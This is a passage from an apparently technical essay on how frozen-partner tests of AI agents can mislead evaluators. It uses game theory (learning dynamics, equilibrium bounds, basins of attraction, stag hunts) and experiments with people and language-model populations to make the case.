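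Piliouras and Yu use Li and Yorke's definition of chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. Small errors about where the agents start can then ruin a forecast. But the definition concerns only some starting points, and most others could still lead to a regular cycle. The proof also covers only agents that begin with identical models. The calculation for small deviations already shows, without chaos theory, that the stable point stops attracting.

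Congestion games were supposed to be safer. When a very large number of drivers choose between routes, each too small to matter alone, the total flow has an essentially unique equilibrium, which minimises a potential. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, showed in July 2026 that this equilibrium can also fail to attract. They take two identical paths on which the delay is x^p, where x is the share of drivers on the path. The equilibrium is an even split, which is also the best possible outcome. Every day the drivers shift towards the path that was quicker, by a multiplicative rule with effective step size a. The even split is stable if

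a < 2^(p+1)/p.

Above that limit, traffic falls into a two-day cycle, with most drivers taking one path one day and the other path the next. As a grows, the average delay approaches 2^p times the delay at the even split. With p = 4, the limit on a is 8 and the average delay can approach 16 times the optimum.

If the raw learning rate is ε and there are N drivers, the effective step size a is roughly ε·N^p, so with p = 4, doubling the number of drivers multiplies a by 16. A designer who knew N and p could choose a learning rate that avoids the problem, but Piliouras and colleagues argue that independent agents will not coordinate on such a choice. That seems right for drivers who react to the delays they experience. It is less convincing for a few companies whose navigation software sets the learning rate centrally, since they can measure the oscillation and lower the rate.

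Piliouras and colleagues also simulated drivers who choose between two unequal paths and adapt by ordinary gradient steps. The equilibrium puts 74% of the traffic on one path, but the simulated share fluctuates chaotically around this figure. The average difference between the two paths' delays still tends to zero, as it would if the drivers were in equilibrium, so a monitor that records only this average would not detect the fluctuations.

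### What averages leave out

Farina and Perdomo offer a more hopeful result for *no-regret* learners, which holds however strongly agents influence one another. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model it could have used throughout, measured on the same data. A no-regret learner's average regret per round tends to zero. Gradient descent has this property for convex losses if its steps shrink at a suitable rate.

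Suppose every player is a no-regret learner. After T rounds, one of those rounds is picked at random, and every player uses its model from that round. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is performatively stable up to an error of at most the largest average regret. This means that, on the data the mixture generates, switching to any single fixed model would not lower a player's expected loss by more than this error.

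A player's expected loss under the mixture is its average loss over the T rounds, apart from sampling noise that averages out. Any fixed alternative faces the same data, so switching to it could lower that average by at most the player's regret divided by T. The argument does not depend on how the data respond to the models, so it holds even when that response is strong or jumps suddenly. For gradient descent with convex losses, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many rounds halve it.

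This does not contradict the chaos theorem, because Piliouras and Yu's agents keep a constant learning rate and may have regret forever. The no-regret condition also rules out some of the worst cycles. When the four agents alternate between 0 and 1, each averages −0.5 a round, but would average 0.031 if it always used 0.25 against the same partners. Its regret is therefore about 0.53 a round, so no-regret learners could not keep alternating this way.

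Farina and Perdomo's mixture, however, describes a random round from the whole history, so it doesn't show where the agents are now or whether they will stay there. In the example with a cutoff at ½, the learner can avoid regret by fitting each new model to all past outcomes instead of only the latest. If it starts at 0, its predictions are 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, which converge to ½. But the outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0, because every second prediction is slightly above the cutoff.

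A stable mixture can also be a bad outcome. Farina and Perdomo point out that stable models produce the highest possible loss in some constructed cases. Like a frozen-partner test, the definition of stability compares alternatives on data already shaped by the old models.

Even the stronger guarantee that every agent's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium allows erratic behaviour. Piliouras and colleagues describe games with six agents and two actions each in which a standard continuous-time learning rule has almost no regret and the averages converge in this way, but the strategies themselves move chaotically forever. This happens only from specially balanced starting points. In their simulations, a tiny imbalance led the agents into one of several simpler cycles instead, and the exact imbalance determined which one.

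A simpler case needs no special starting point. With the earlier payoffs x1·x2 and −x1·x2, agents that adjust continuously from x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0 circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.5. Agent 1's strategy changes at the rate x2, so the total of x2 over any period equals the change in x1, which is never more than 1. The average of x2 therefore tends to zero, and by the same argument so does the average of x1. Agent 1's payoffs add up to half the change in x1², which is also bounded, so its average regret tends to zero, as does agent 2's.

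At any given time, however, the agents are as far from equilibrium as when they started. Suppose an evaluator freezes agent 2 when x2 is 0.5. The test shows that agent 1 should choose 1, for a payoff of 0.5. Half a cycle later x2 is −0.5, and the same choice loses 0.5.

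## How far a frozen-partner result can be off

Releasing a new agent changes the game its partners play, so even a unique, stable equilibrium usually moves. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) shows that for any equilibrium of any game, an arbitrarily small change to the game can stop that joint strategy from being an equilibrium. An evaluator therefore can't expect partners to keep exactly the strategies frozen in the test. But if the partners' game is strongly monotone, there is a limit to how far their strategies can move.

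### How far the partners move

The limit comes from the theory of variational inequalities. A *variational inequality* is the problem of finding a point x* in an allowed set such that

F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every allowed x,

where F is a given function. If F lists the slopes of the agents' costs, it equals −v, and the condition becomes v(x*)·(x − x*) ≤ 0. In other words, no agent can gain by a small allowed move away from x*. Parise and Ozdaglar recall that when each agent's cost is smooth and convex in its own strategy, the solutions of this problem are exactly the Nash equilibria. Results about how solutions move when F changes therefore also hold for equilibria.

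Let a be the tested agent's strategy, which stays fixed after release, let z be the partners' joint strategy, and let w(z, a) list the partners' payoff slopes. Suppose the partners' game is strongly monotone with constant μ when a is held fixed, and that changing a by one unit changes w by at most L. Let z and z′ be the partners' equilibria when the agent plays a and a′.

1. No partner can gain by leaving either equilibrium, so the steps that proved uniqueness give (w(z, a) − w(z′, a′))·(z − z′) ≥ 0.
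2. Subtracting and adding w(z′, a) splits the left side into (w(z, a) − w(z′, a))·(z − z′) and (w(z′, a) − w(z′, a′))·(z − z′).
3. By strong monotonicity, the first part is at most −μ·|z − z′|². The second is at most L·|a − a′|·|z − z′|.
4. The two parts add up to at least zero, so μ·|z − z′|² ≤ L·|a − a′|·|z − z′|, and therefore

|z − z′| ≤ (L/μ)·|a − a′|.

If the measured outcome changes by at most K per unit of partner movement, the frozen-partner result is off by at most K·(L/μ)·|a − a′|, provided the partners settle at their new equilibrium.

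In the shared server game with b = 0.5, suppose the developer releases agent 1 at 0.8 instead of 2/3. The partner's slope is 1 − x2 − 0.5·x1, so μ is 1 and L is 0.5. The bound on the partner's move is therefore 0.5·0.133 = 0.067, and the partner moves exactly that far, from 2/3 to 0.6.

| Agent 1 at 0.8 | Partner frozen at 2/3 | Partner after responding |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's use | 0.667 | 0.6 |
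| Agent 1's payoff (proxy objective) | 0.213 | 0.24 |
| Smaller of the two uses (true objective) | 0.667 | 0.6 |

The bound is less precise when there are more partners. With four agents and b = 0.5, the game among the three partners has μ = 0.5, and L is 0.5·√3 ≈ 0.87. If agent 1 moves from 0.4 to 0.8, the bound allows the partners a joint distance of 0.69, but each of them moves only from 0.4 to 0.3, a joint distance of 0.17. The bound is loose here because μ measures the partners' resistance to the push they resist least, which makes one partner use more and another less. Agent 1 pushes all three the same way, and they resist that four times as strongly.

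Parise and Ozdaglar give a formula that avoids this loss. When no strategy is at a limit, the partners' movement solves a set of linear equations in which the matrix of their payoff slopes times the movement equals minus the change in slopes that the agent caused. In the example, agent 1 lowers each partner's slope by 0.2. If all three partners move by d, their slopes change by −2·d, so −2·d = 0.2 and d = −0.1. The formula is exact for quadratic payoffs and a good approximation for others when the change is small.

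They also prove the L/μ bound under a weaker condition than strong monotonicity, extending a 1988 result by Dafermos. For any two joint strategies, at least one agent's part of the monotonicity sum must be sufficiently negative, even if the whole sum is not. This has to hold in only one of the two games, so the changed game might have several equilibria, all of which would lie within the bound.

Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable agents to cause sharper shifts in their partners' behaviour. A more capable agent might move further from what its partners are used to, or affect their payoffs more strongly (a larger L). Either would increase the possible error proportionally. The partners' equilibrium could jump only if μ fell to zero or their payoff slopes changed abruptly with the agent's strategy.

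### Tests that start away from equilibrium

So far the frozen partners were at equilibrium with the old agent. Partners taken from logs or from a training run may not be. Strong monotonicity also limits this error. At the equilibrium x*, v(x*)·(x − x*) is at most zero, so the definition of strong monotonicity gives

μ·|x − x*|² ≤ v(x)·(x* − x) ≤ |v(x)|·|x − x*|,

and hence |x − x*| ≤ |v(x)|/μ. An evaluator can measure the payoff slopes at the tested point and divide by μ, without knowing where the equilibrium is.

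With b = 0.5 and both agents at 0.6, each agent's payoff slope is 1 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.1, so |v| is 0.141. The whole game has μ = 0.5, so the bound on the distance to equilibrium is |v|/μ = 0.283. The actual distance is 0.094, a third of the bound, because both agents are below equilibrium and a shared deviation changes the payoff slopes three times as much as an opposite deviation of the same size. If one agent were 0.1 above equilibrium and the other 0.1 below, the bound and the actual distance would both be 0.141.

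If the equilibrium is at a limit, |v(x)| can be large even at the equilibrium, because an agent that already uses the whole service may still have a positive payoff slope that it can't act on. Ji, Lan and Zhu (2026), in *Computation of Strong Solutions to Stochastic Variational Inequalities*, therefore use a *residual*, which leaves out the part of the slopes that pushes against a limit. If the residual is at most ε, the distance to the equilibrium is at most ε/μ. *Variational Inequalities Governed By Strongly Pseudomonotone Operators* (2018) credits a widely used bound of this kind to Facchinei and Pang and recommends it as a stopping rule for solvers.

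The same calculation can replace the separate estimate of L. If the new agent is held at the strategy it will use after release, the size of the frozen partners' own payoff slopes, divided by the μ of the partners' game, limits how far the partners will move, whether or not they started at equilibrium. With agent 1 at 0.8 and agent 2 frozen at 2/3, agent 2's slope is −0.067 and μ is 1, so the limit is 0.067, which is again the distance agent 2 actually moves.

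Running more episodes against the same frozen partners makes the score more precise but doesn't reduce this error. Some of that effort is better spent finding a test point closer to equilibrium, which Ji and colleagues' method does from noisy slope measurements. It needs roughly 1/ε² measurements to reach a residual of ε, so halving the residual takes about four times as many. Under the best earlier general guarantee, which needed about 1/ε⁴, halving it took about sixteen times as many. The method doesn't require μ, but the evaluator still needs μ to turn the residual into a distance.

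### Sensitivity before uniqueness is lost

The shared server game has one equilibrium for every b between 0 and 1, but a small error in the payoffs moves that equilibrium much further when b is near 1. Suppose a unit of use is worth 0.02 more to agent 1, and 0.02 less to agent 2, than the test's payoff formula assumed. If both agents adapt, agent 1's use rises by 0.02/(1 − b) and agent 2's falls by the same amount, unless one of them reaches a limit first.

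| b | μ = 1 − b | Use by each agent before the error | Change in each agent's use | Smaller use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.04 | 0.627 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.1 | 0.456 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.2 | 0.326 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.513 | 0.4 | 0.113 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.503 | about 0.5 | 0 |

At b = 0.99 the equilibrium is still unique, but a tiny error gives one agent the whole service. The agents drift to the same outcome at b = 1.5, where there are three equilibria. An evaluator who records only that the equilibrium is unique would miss the difference between the first row and the last.

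An error with the same sign for both agents does little harm. It changes each agent's use by 0.02/(1 + b), which is only about 0.01 at b = 0.95. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) gives one formula that covers both cases. It splits a change in incentives into independent patterns, one for each eigenvalue λ of the network. The equilibrium response to each pattern is that pattern multiplied by 1/(1 − β·λ), where β is the strength of the agents' effect on one another. β is negative when more use by one agent makes use less worthwhile for the others. Here β is −b, and λ is 1 for equal changes and −1 for opposite changes.

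Each agent's use discourages the other's, so opposite changes reinforce each other. Galeotti and colleagues find that in such games a planner with a limited but large budget does best by pushing neighbours in opposite directions, so errors with that pattern are the most dangerous for an evaluator.

The same thing happens in games with curved payoffs. Parise and Ozdaglar describe a race in which a competitor works harder as its rival catches up but eases off once the rival is far ahead. With effort between 1 and 5, the best response to a rival's effort z is 1 + γ·z·(5 − z), capped at 5. For two competitors, the equilibrium is unique until γ reaches 0.4866, where two unequal equilibria appear and the equal one becomes unstable. By their formula, small opposite errors in the best responses grow by a factor of about 2.6 at γ = 0.4, 13 at 0.47 and 33 at 0.48. A modest error in estimating γ can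 therefore matter more than the difference between two candidate agents.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a game that ranks AI agents. Two players each choose a mixture of agents, and a player scores when people prefer its mixture to the other's. A penalty on uneven mixtures makes the equilibrium unique, but errors in the estimated preferences can still move it by up to 1/κ times their size, where κ is the penalty strength. For two agents and a penalty of κ/2 times the sum of squared shares, an error of 0.02 in the preference margin changes each agent's share by 0.01 if κ is 1, but by 0.2 if κ is 0.05. A stronger penalty reduces the effect of errors, but it also pulls the mixture towards equal shares, whatever people prefer. Ma and colleagues instead correct the preference estimates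 so that errors in the models used to make them largely cancel.

In the shared server game, this amplification happens only if both agents adapt. If agent 1's strategy stays fixed after release, agent 2 moves by only b times agent 1's change, even at b = 0.99, because μ for a single partner is always 1. The evaluator should therefore use the μ of the partners' game if the tested agent will stay fixed, and the μ of the whole game if its owner will keep retraining it. If there are several partners, the game among them can also be close to losing uniqueness, and fixing the tested agent then doesn't prevent the amplification.

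### The proxy objective and the true objective

The bound on partner movement must be multiplied by a different K for each objective. With agent 1's use at 0.8 and b = 0.5, its payoff, the proxy, changes by 0.4 per unit of agent 2's use, so it can be off by 0.4·0.067 = 0.027. The true objective, the smaller of the two uses, changes by at most 1 per unit, so it can be off by 0.067. These bounds limit the size of an error but not its direction. Here both errors are as large as the bounds allow, but the proxy rises while the true objective falls.

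The frozen test also understates the importance of the agent's own deviation. Moving from 2/3 to 0.8 against the frozen partner lowers agent 1's payoff by only 0.009, because the loss near the peak grows with the square of the deviation. The effect of the partner's response grows in proportion to the deviation. It is three times as large as the loss in this case, and more than thirty times as large for a deviation of 0.01.

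A frozen test can rank agents in the wrong order even when the equilibrium is unique and stable. Against the frozen partner, an agent at 2/3 earns 0.222 and an agent at 0.8 earns 0.213. Once the partner responds, the agent at 0.8 earns 0.24, more than the agent at 2/3. The overseer would still prefer the agent at 2/3, which leaves both users with 2/3, so here the frozen score happens to match the true objective better.

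*ConventionPlay* (2026) reports a similar reversal with trained agents. Its agent tries for a more valuable convention before settling on one. When conventions differed in value, the agent did up to 5% worse than the baselines with partners that kept to a fixed convention, but 10–50% better with partners that adapted. A test with only fixed partners would have favoured the baselines. The L/μ bound could not have predicted the size of the reversal, because each convention is a separate equilibrium. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) studies a cooking game in which two cooks have to choose the same one of three recipes. A partner that switches recipes jumps from one equilibrium to another, and no strong monotonicity constant exists to limit the jump.

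A small change in behaviour can still cause a large loss in the true objective if that objective has a sharp threshold nearby. Suppose the overseer needs each agent to get at least 0.65 of the service. In the frozen test the partner's use is 0.667, which passes, but once the partner responds its use falls to 0.6 and the requirement fails. No finite K bounds the change in a pass-or-fail outcome at its threshold. The evaluator can instead compare the margin with how far the partner could move. Here the margin is 0.017 and the partner moves by half of agent 1's change, so the requirement is safe only if agent 1 stays at or below 0.7.

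Thresholds are harder to see when small actions add up over time. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained policies to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy that overweighted the cost of insulin. When a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step, patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. They prove that limiting how much a policy's choice of actions changes in each situation generally can't guarantee anything about the true objective. If an evaluator measures |a − a′| by these per-situation changes, K can be very large.

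They get a guarantee by comparing how often each combination of situation and action occurs. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true objective under the original behaviour, and let χ² measure how much the frequencies have changed. It is zero if they are the same and infinite if something occurs that never occurred before. With changes in both objectives measured in standard deviations under the original behaviour,

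change in true objective ≥ (1/r)·[change in proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

Laidlaw and colleagues consider one agent whose policy changes while its environment follows fixed rules. But their proof uses only how often each situation occurs before and after the change, so the inequality also covers changes that partners cause, as long as the recorded situations include everything the two objectives depend on. Suppose the correlation r is 0.9, the proxy stays the same, and one rare situation grows from 1% of the test to 6% of deployment. Then χ² is about 0.25, and the true objective can fall by at most 0.24 standard deviations. If a situation occurs in deployment that never occurred in the test, the inequality gives no guarantee, however high the correlation was.

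Even a perfect bound only limits how far the deployed outcome can be from the tested one, and the tested one may be poor. If N agents share the server with b = 0.5, the game has a single equilibrium and μ is 0.5 for every N. At that equilibrium, two agents earn 89% of what they could if they agreed to use less, four earn 64%, and twenty earn 18%. The models that retraining settles on may be poor too. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, show how to put confidence intervals around the models that several retraining lenders would settle on. More data would narrow those intervals but wouldn't bring the lenders closer to a good outcome.

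## How adaptation reaches an untested equilibrium

The error bounds in the previous section apply only if the partners settle at the equilibrium close to the tested point. In a game with several equilibria, they may settle at another one. If the tested equilibrium repels adapting agents, any small error is enough to start them moving away. If it attracts them, they leave only after a large disturbance, a change in payoffs or an unlucky run of mistakes.

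### Eleven rounds on the shared server

With b = 1.5, the shared server has equilibria at (0.4, 0.4), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose an evaluator tested agent 1 at (0.4, 0.4), and the agents start work at (0.41, 0.39). In each round, both play a best response to the other's latest use. Agent 1 moves to 1 − 1.5·0.39 = 0.415 and agent 2 to 1 − 1.5·0.41 = 0.385. Both deviations from 0.4 grow by half each round until agent 2's use reaches zero.

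| Round | Agent 1's use | Agent 2's use | Agent 1's payoff (proxy objective) | Both payoffs added | Smaller use (true objective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0.390 | 0.086 | 0.160 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.434 | 0.366 | 0.101 | 0.162 | 0.366 |
| 6 | 0.514 | 0.286 | 0.161 | 0.186 | 0.286 |
| 9 | 0.784 | 0.016 | 0.458 | 0.456 | 0.016 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At the tested equilibrium, the proxy was 0.08 and the true objective was 0.4. Eleven rounds later, the proxy is 0.5 and the true objective is 0. The proxy rises in every round. Adding agent 2's payoff to it doesn't reveal the problem, because the sum also triples, since a single user with the server to itself suffers no congestion. Only agent 2's own payoff, which falls from 0.074 to 0, reveals the problem.

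More careful training would delay the agents' move away from the equilibrium by only a few rounds. If they start ten times closer to it, at (0.401, 0.399), they reach (1, 0) after 16 rounds instead of 11. Agent 1 would also pass a new frozen-partner test at (1, 0), because with agent 2 frozen at zero, agent 1's best choice is to use the whole service, which it already does.

Which agent wins depends on the starting point and the adaptation rule. If both adjust continuously along their payoff slopes, the difference x1 − x2 grows at a rate equal to half its current size. Every start with x1 above x2 therefore leads to (1, 0), and every start with x2 above x1 leads to (0, 1). The tested equilibrium is on the border between these two basins of attraction.

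Best responses divide the same starting points differently. At (0.45, 0.42), for example, both agents' values are slightly above 0.4, and agent 1's is higher.

| Adaptation rule | Where the agents end up from (0.45, 0.42) |
|---|---|
| Continuous adjustment | (1, 0) |
| Best responses in turn, agent 2 first | (1, 0) |
| Best responses in turn, agent 1 first | (0, 1) |
| Best responses, both at once | Alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

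If agent 1 moves first, it responds to 0.42 by cutting its use to 0.37 and loses its lead. So even with a complete list of the equilibria, the evaluator still could not tell which one this group will reach.

### A tested equilibrium that attracts

The *stag hunt* is the standard example of a game with a good equilibrium and a safe one. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) traces it to Rousseau's discussion of the social contract. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

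If a hunter expects its partner to choose stag with probability p, stag has an expected payoff of 4p, which is better than hare only when p is above 75%. In a large population whose members meet in random pairs and gradually switch to whichever option currently has the higher expected payoff, everyone ends up hunting stag if more than 75% do so at the start, and hare if fewer do. Exactly 75% is a third equilibrium because the two options have the same expected payoff, but even the smallest disturbance moves the population away from it.

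In an all-stag population, a frozen-partner test correctly shows that the agent should hunt stag, which pays 4, rather than hare, which pays 3. The equilibrium is also stable. If 10% of the population drifts to hare, stag still pays 3.6, so the drifters return to stag. But the test does not show how far the population can drift before hare pays more, which happens when fewer than 75% hunt stag.

Many common learning rules share this pattern. *Follow-the-regularised-leader* is a large family of no-regret rules in which each agent adds up what every action would have earned so far, then chooses the probabilities that maximise this total minus a penalty. The penalty stops the agent from committing to one action too early. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) builds on earlier work on these rules. According to that earlier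 work, in games with finite lists of actions, the points that attract nearby agents are exactly the *strict* equilibria, where each agent's action is better than every alternative. All-stag and all-hare are both strict, but the 75% mixture is not.

Strictness makes an equilibrium stable here because a small change in the partners' behaviour can't reverse a clear payoff gap. This argument fails when agents choose from a continuous range. On the shared server at (0.4, 0.4), each agent's choice is strictly better than any other, but the best choice shifts by 1.5 times any change in the partner's use, so adaptation moves the agents further away after a small deviation. At (1, 0), agent 2's best response stays at zero unless agent 1's use falls below 2/3, so the agents return to this equilibrium after a small deviation.

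Knowing which option agents prefer in each situation isn't enough to locate the border. If the payoff for hare were 1 instead of 3, agents in the stag hunt would have the same preferences, but stag would survive with more than 25% of the population. Abbadi and colleagues show that preferences can be misleading even about stability. They construct a three-player game in which no player can gain by leaving a certain set of outcomes, yet learning agents that start very close to the set drift away from it.

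Crawford (2013), in *Behavioral Economics*, compares the main families of learning rules that economists fit to human play. Under some rules, players repeat actions that have worked well. Under others, they respond to their beliefs about the other players, and some rules combine the two. All of them normally converge to some equilibrium. Crawford suggests that the details of the rule mainly affect how often a group jumps from one basin of attraction to another.

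### Shocks at release

A frozen-partner test usually adds one new agent to a group of existing partners, while a release may add thousands of copies on the same day. Suppose a developer tests a stag-hunting agent and a hare-hunting agent with partners from an early stage of training, when only 70% of them hunted stag. The stag hunter scores 4·0.7 = 2.8 and the hare hunter scores 3, so the developer releases the hare hunter, although all the partners have learned to hunt stag by the time of the release.

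A few copies would do little harm. But if copies replace 30% of the population and keep hunting hare, stag pays the remaining agents 2.8, less than the 3 they can get from hare, so they switch. A group that earned 4 each now earns 3 each. The released agent scored 3 in the test and earns 3 in deployment, so its train-test-deploy gap is zero, and the whole loss is in outcomes that the developer did not measure.

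The speed of the release matters if the copies can learn. When copies replace 10% of the population at a time, each batch learns that stag yields 3.6 and switches to it before the next batch arrives. Releasing all the copies at once would move the group to hare.

Trivedi and colleagues argue in general terms that the timing, scale and interface of a deployment may decide which equilibrium a group reaches. They add that network effects, infrastructure and habits may then make the new equilibrium hard or impossible to leave. They base this on older threshold models and studies of lock-in, not on measurements of deployed AI agents. Pricing programs that re-learn high prices with new partners come closest to a direct demonstration, but that evidence also comes from simulations.

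### Slow changes that are hard to undo

A group can also leave a stable equilibrium because the equilibrium disappears. Suppose the payoff for hare is h instead of 3, and one choice in ten is a mistake. When everyone intends to hunt stag, 90% do so, and the average payoff for stag is 3.6. As h rises from 3 to 3.5, behaviour doesn't change. Once h passes 3.6, stag is no longer a best response, and the whole group moves to hare.

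If h then returns to 3, everyone still intends to hunt hare. Only the 10% who make mistakes hunt stag, so hunting stag pays 0.4 and nobody has a reason to switch back. The group returns to stag on its own only if h falls below 0.4. When h is between 0.4 and 3.6, either outcome can persist, and which one an observer sees depends on the group's history. This dependence is called *hysteresis*.

When the agents switch from stag to hare, they lose nothing, because both yield about 3.6. The loss appears when someone restores the old payoffs, and agents that used to get 3.6 from hunting stag now get 3 from hare. An overseer could easily blame the restoration for a loss that the earlier switch caused.

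Repeated frozen-partner tests would give some warning in this case if the evaluator recorded the margin between the best option and the next best. That margin, the advantage of stag over hare, shrinks from 0.6 to zero as h rises. An evaluator who recorded only which option is best would see no change until the best option switched from stag to hare.

The shared server behaves differently. Suppose congestion rises from b = 0.5 to b = 1.5, and agent 1 takes over the service. If b then returns to 0.5, agent 2's payoff slope at zero use is 1 − b = 0.5, so it starts using the service again. The agents go back to 2/3 each because the restored game has only one equilibrium and their adaptation leads to it from any starting point. If b fell only to 1.1, agent 2's slope would still be −0.1, and agent 1 would keep the whole service.

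### Rare mistakes over a long time

Even with constant payoffs and no shocks, occasional mistakes will eventually carry a finite group out of any basin. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, modeled agents who mostly respond to what others have been doing but occasionally choose at random. As these mistakes become rarer, the group spends almost all of its time in the long run at the equilibria that take the most simultaneous mistakes to leave.

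Take 20 stag hunters who respond in each round to what the other 19 did in the previous one. Five mistaken hare hunters in one round are enough to turn the group to hare, since each remaining stag hunter then sees only 14 of 19 others hunting stag, or 74%. To get from all-hare back to all-stag takes sixteen mistakes at once. If each agent errs 1% of the time, the probability of at least five mistakes in a round is about

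C(20, 5)·0.01⁵·0.99¹⁵ ≈ 1.3 in a million,

where C(20, 5) = 15,504 is the number of ways to choose five agents out of 20. With the small chance of six or more included, this happens once in about 730,000 rounds. Sixteen mistakes at once happen about once in 2·10²⁸ rounds. In the long run the group therefore hunts hare almost all the time, although stag pays everyone more.

In two-player, two-option games like this one, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium survives. When the payoffs are symmetric, this is the equilibrium where both players choose the option that does better against a partner who picks each option half the time. Hare averages 3 against such a partner, and stag averages 2.

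For an evaluator, how long a group takes to tip matters more than where it settles in the limit. At one round every fifteen minutes, 730,000 rounds take about 21 years. If agents err 5% of the time, the same group tips about once in 390 rounds, or every four days. With 100 agents and the same error rate, the wait is more than 50 billion rounds. Long-run selection is therefore a practical concern for small, noisy groups, but hardly one for large groups in which everybody meets everybody.

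Large groups lose this protection if each agent deals with only a few others. If the 20 hunters form a ring and each responds only to its two neighbours, a hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour expects 2 from stag and switches to hare. Two neighbours who hunt hare by mistake are then enough to switch the whole ring, because they keep each other hunting hare and the change spreads by one hunter on each side per round. With a 1% error rate, some pair of neighbours errs together about once in 500 rounds. A longer ring starts to switch even sooner, because it has more pairs of neighbours.

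The theorem also depends on how likely agents are to make each kind of mistake. If the 20 hunters in the fully mixed group chose stag by mistake one time in ten, but hare only one time in ten thousand, sixteen mistakes towards stag would be more likely than five towards hare, and the group would spend most of its time hunting stag. AI agents from one vendor may well share a bias like this. They may also make the same mistake at the same time. The calculation assumes they don't, and if they did, every waiting time given here would be shorter.

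### Experiments with people

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran a version of the stag hunt with seven levels of effort. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.20·(lowest effort in the group) − 0.10·(own effort).

Any effort level is a strict equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. The players knew the payoffs, could not talk, and learned the group's lowest effort after every round.

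If players choose only between efforts 7 and 1, effort 7 pays $1.30 when all the others choose it too and $0.10 when anyone chooses 1, while effort 1 always pays $0.70. Choosing 7 therefore pays more on average only if the chance that *all* the others do so is more than 50%. In a pair, the one partner must be more than 50% likely to choose 7, but in a group of 15, each of the 14 others must be more than 95% likely to do so if they choose independently, since 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. The basin of the best equilibrium thus shrinks quickly as the group grows, even though the payoffs stay the same.

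The results agree with this calculation. Crawford reports that in groups of 14 to 16 students, first choices varied widely, and 72% of the players had reached the lowest effort by the tenth round. In later lecture notes, Crawford reports that all nine large-group runs drifted down towards the worst equilibrium.

The experimenters then removed the cost of effort and later restored it. Without the cost, 84% of the players chose 7 at once, and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. When the cost returned, the groups collapsed again despite those five rounds of high effort, and within five rounds 84% of the players were at the lowest effort. Restoring the old payoffs brought back the old behaviour here, unlike in the stag hunt with a changing hare payoff, because the old behaviour was the bad equilibrium, whose basin covers almost all starting points in a large group.

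Some of the same players then played the original game in pairs. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of the players reached the highest effort within seven rounds, and 12 of 14 pairs ended at the best equilibrium. When players got a new partner every round, their efforts showed no clear trend. Crawford's explanation is that in a fixed pair it can be worthwhile for a player to choose a high effort for a few rounds to teach the partner, whereas with changing partners somebody else benefits from the teaching.

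Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, notes that groups of six or more usually fall to a minimum of 1 or 2 and groups of two or three usually stay higher, even though the spread of first choices does not depend on group size. Partners frozen after the first round would therefore look much the same in a group of three as in a group of fifteen.

The outcome differs sharply when payoffs depend on the median effort, because one careless player in a group of nine can hardly move the median. In a follow-up by the same team, players earned more when the median was higher and lost money in proportion to the square of their distance from it. Crawford's lecture notes report that the group settled on its first median in all 12 runs. That median varied between runs and was usually not the best one. A test of one group in this game would therefore predict that group's play reliably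 but be a poor guide to other groups.

Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, tested the border between basins. They designed a game with better and worse equilibria and calculated where the border would be if players followed *fictitious play*, responding to the average of past behaviour. They predicted that groups starting on different sides of the border would move apart, and the experiment confirmed this. Small differences at the start decided which equilibrium a group reached, and some groups ended at a worse one because of a minor accident in the first rounds.

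This is good evidence that basins exist and that an evaluator can sometimes calculate them in advance. But the players were people who saw a payoff table, and they played a few dozen rounds at most.

### Experiments with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli looked for the same effects in groups of language-model agents. In the main experiments, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs and each picked a name from a list of letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five encounters but did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

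All four models tested settled on a shared name, three of them within about 15 rounds. Any name would work equally well, so each is a separate equilibrium. But the groups favoured certain names, and tests of single agents did not reveal this. Given the names Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from half. By its third encounter, it chose M 56.3% of the time. The agent responded differently to mirror-image histories. After one sequence of two mismatches it chose M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with the names swapped it chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated encounters amplified this asymmetry into a group preference.

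The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one name and added a *committed minority*, agents that always use the other name. An agent that never learns after release keeps its tested policy in the same way, so it can act as part of such a minority without any hostile intent.

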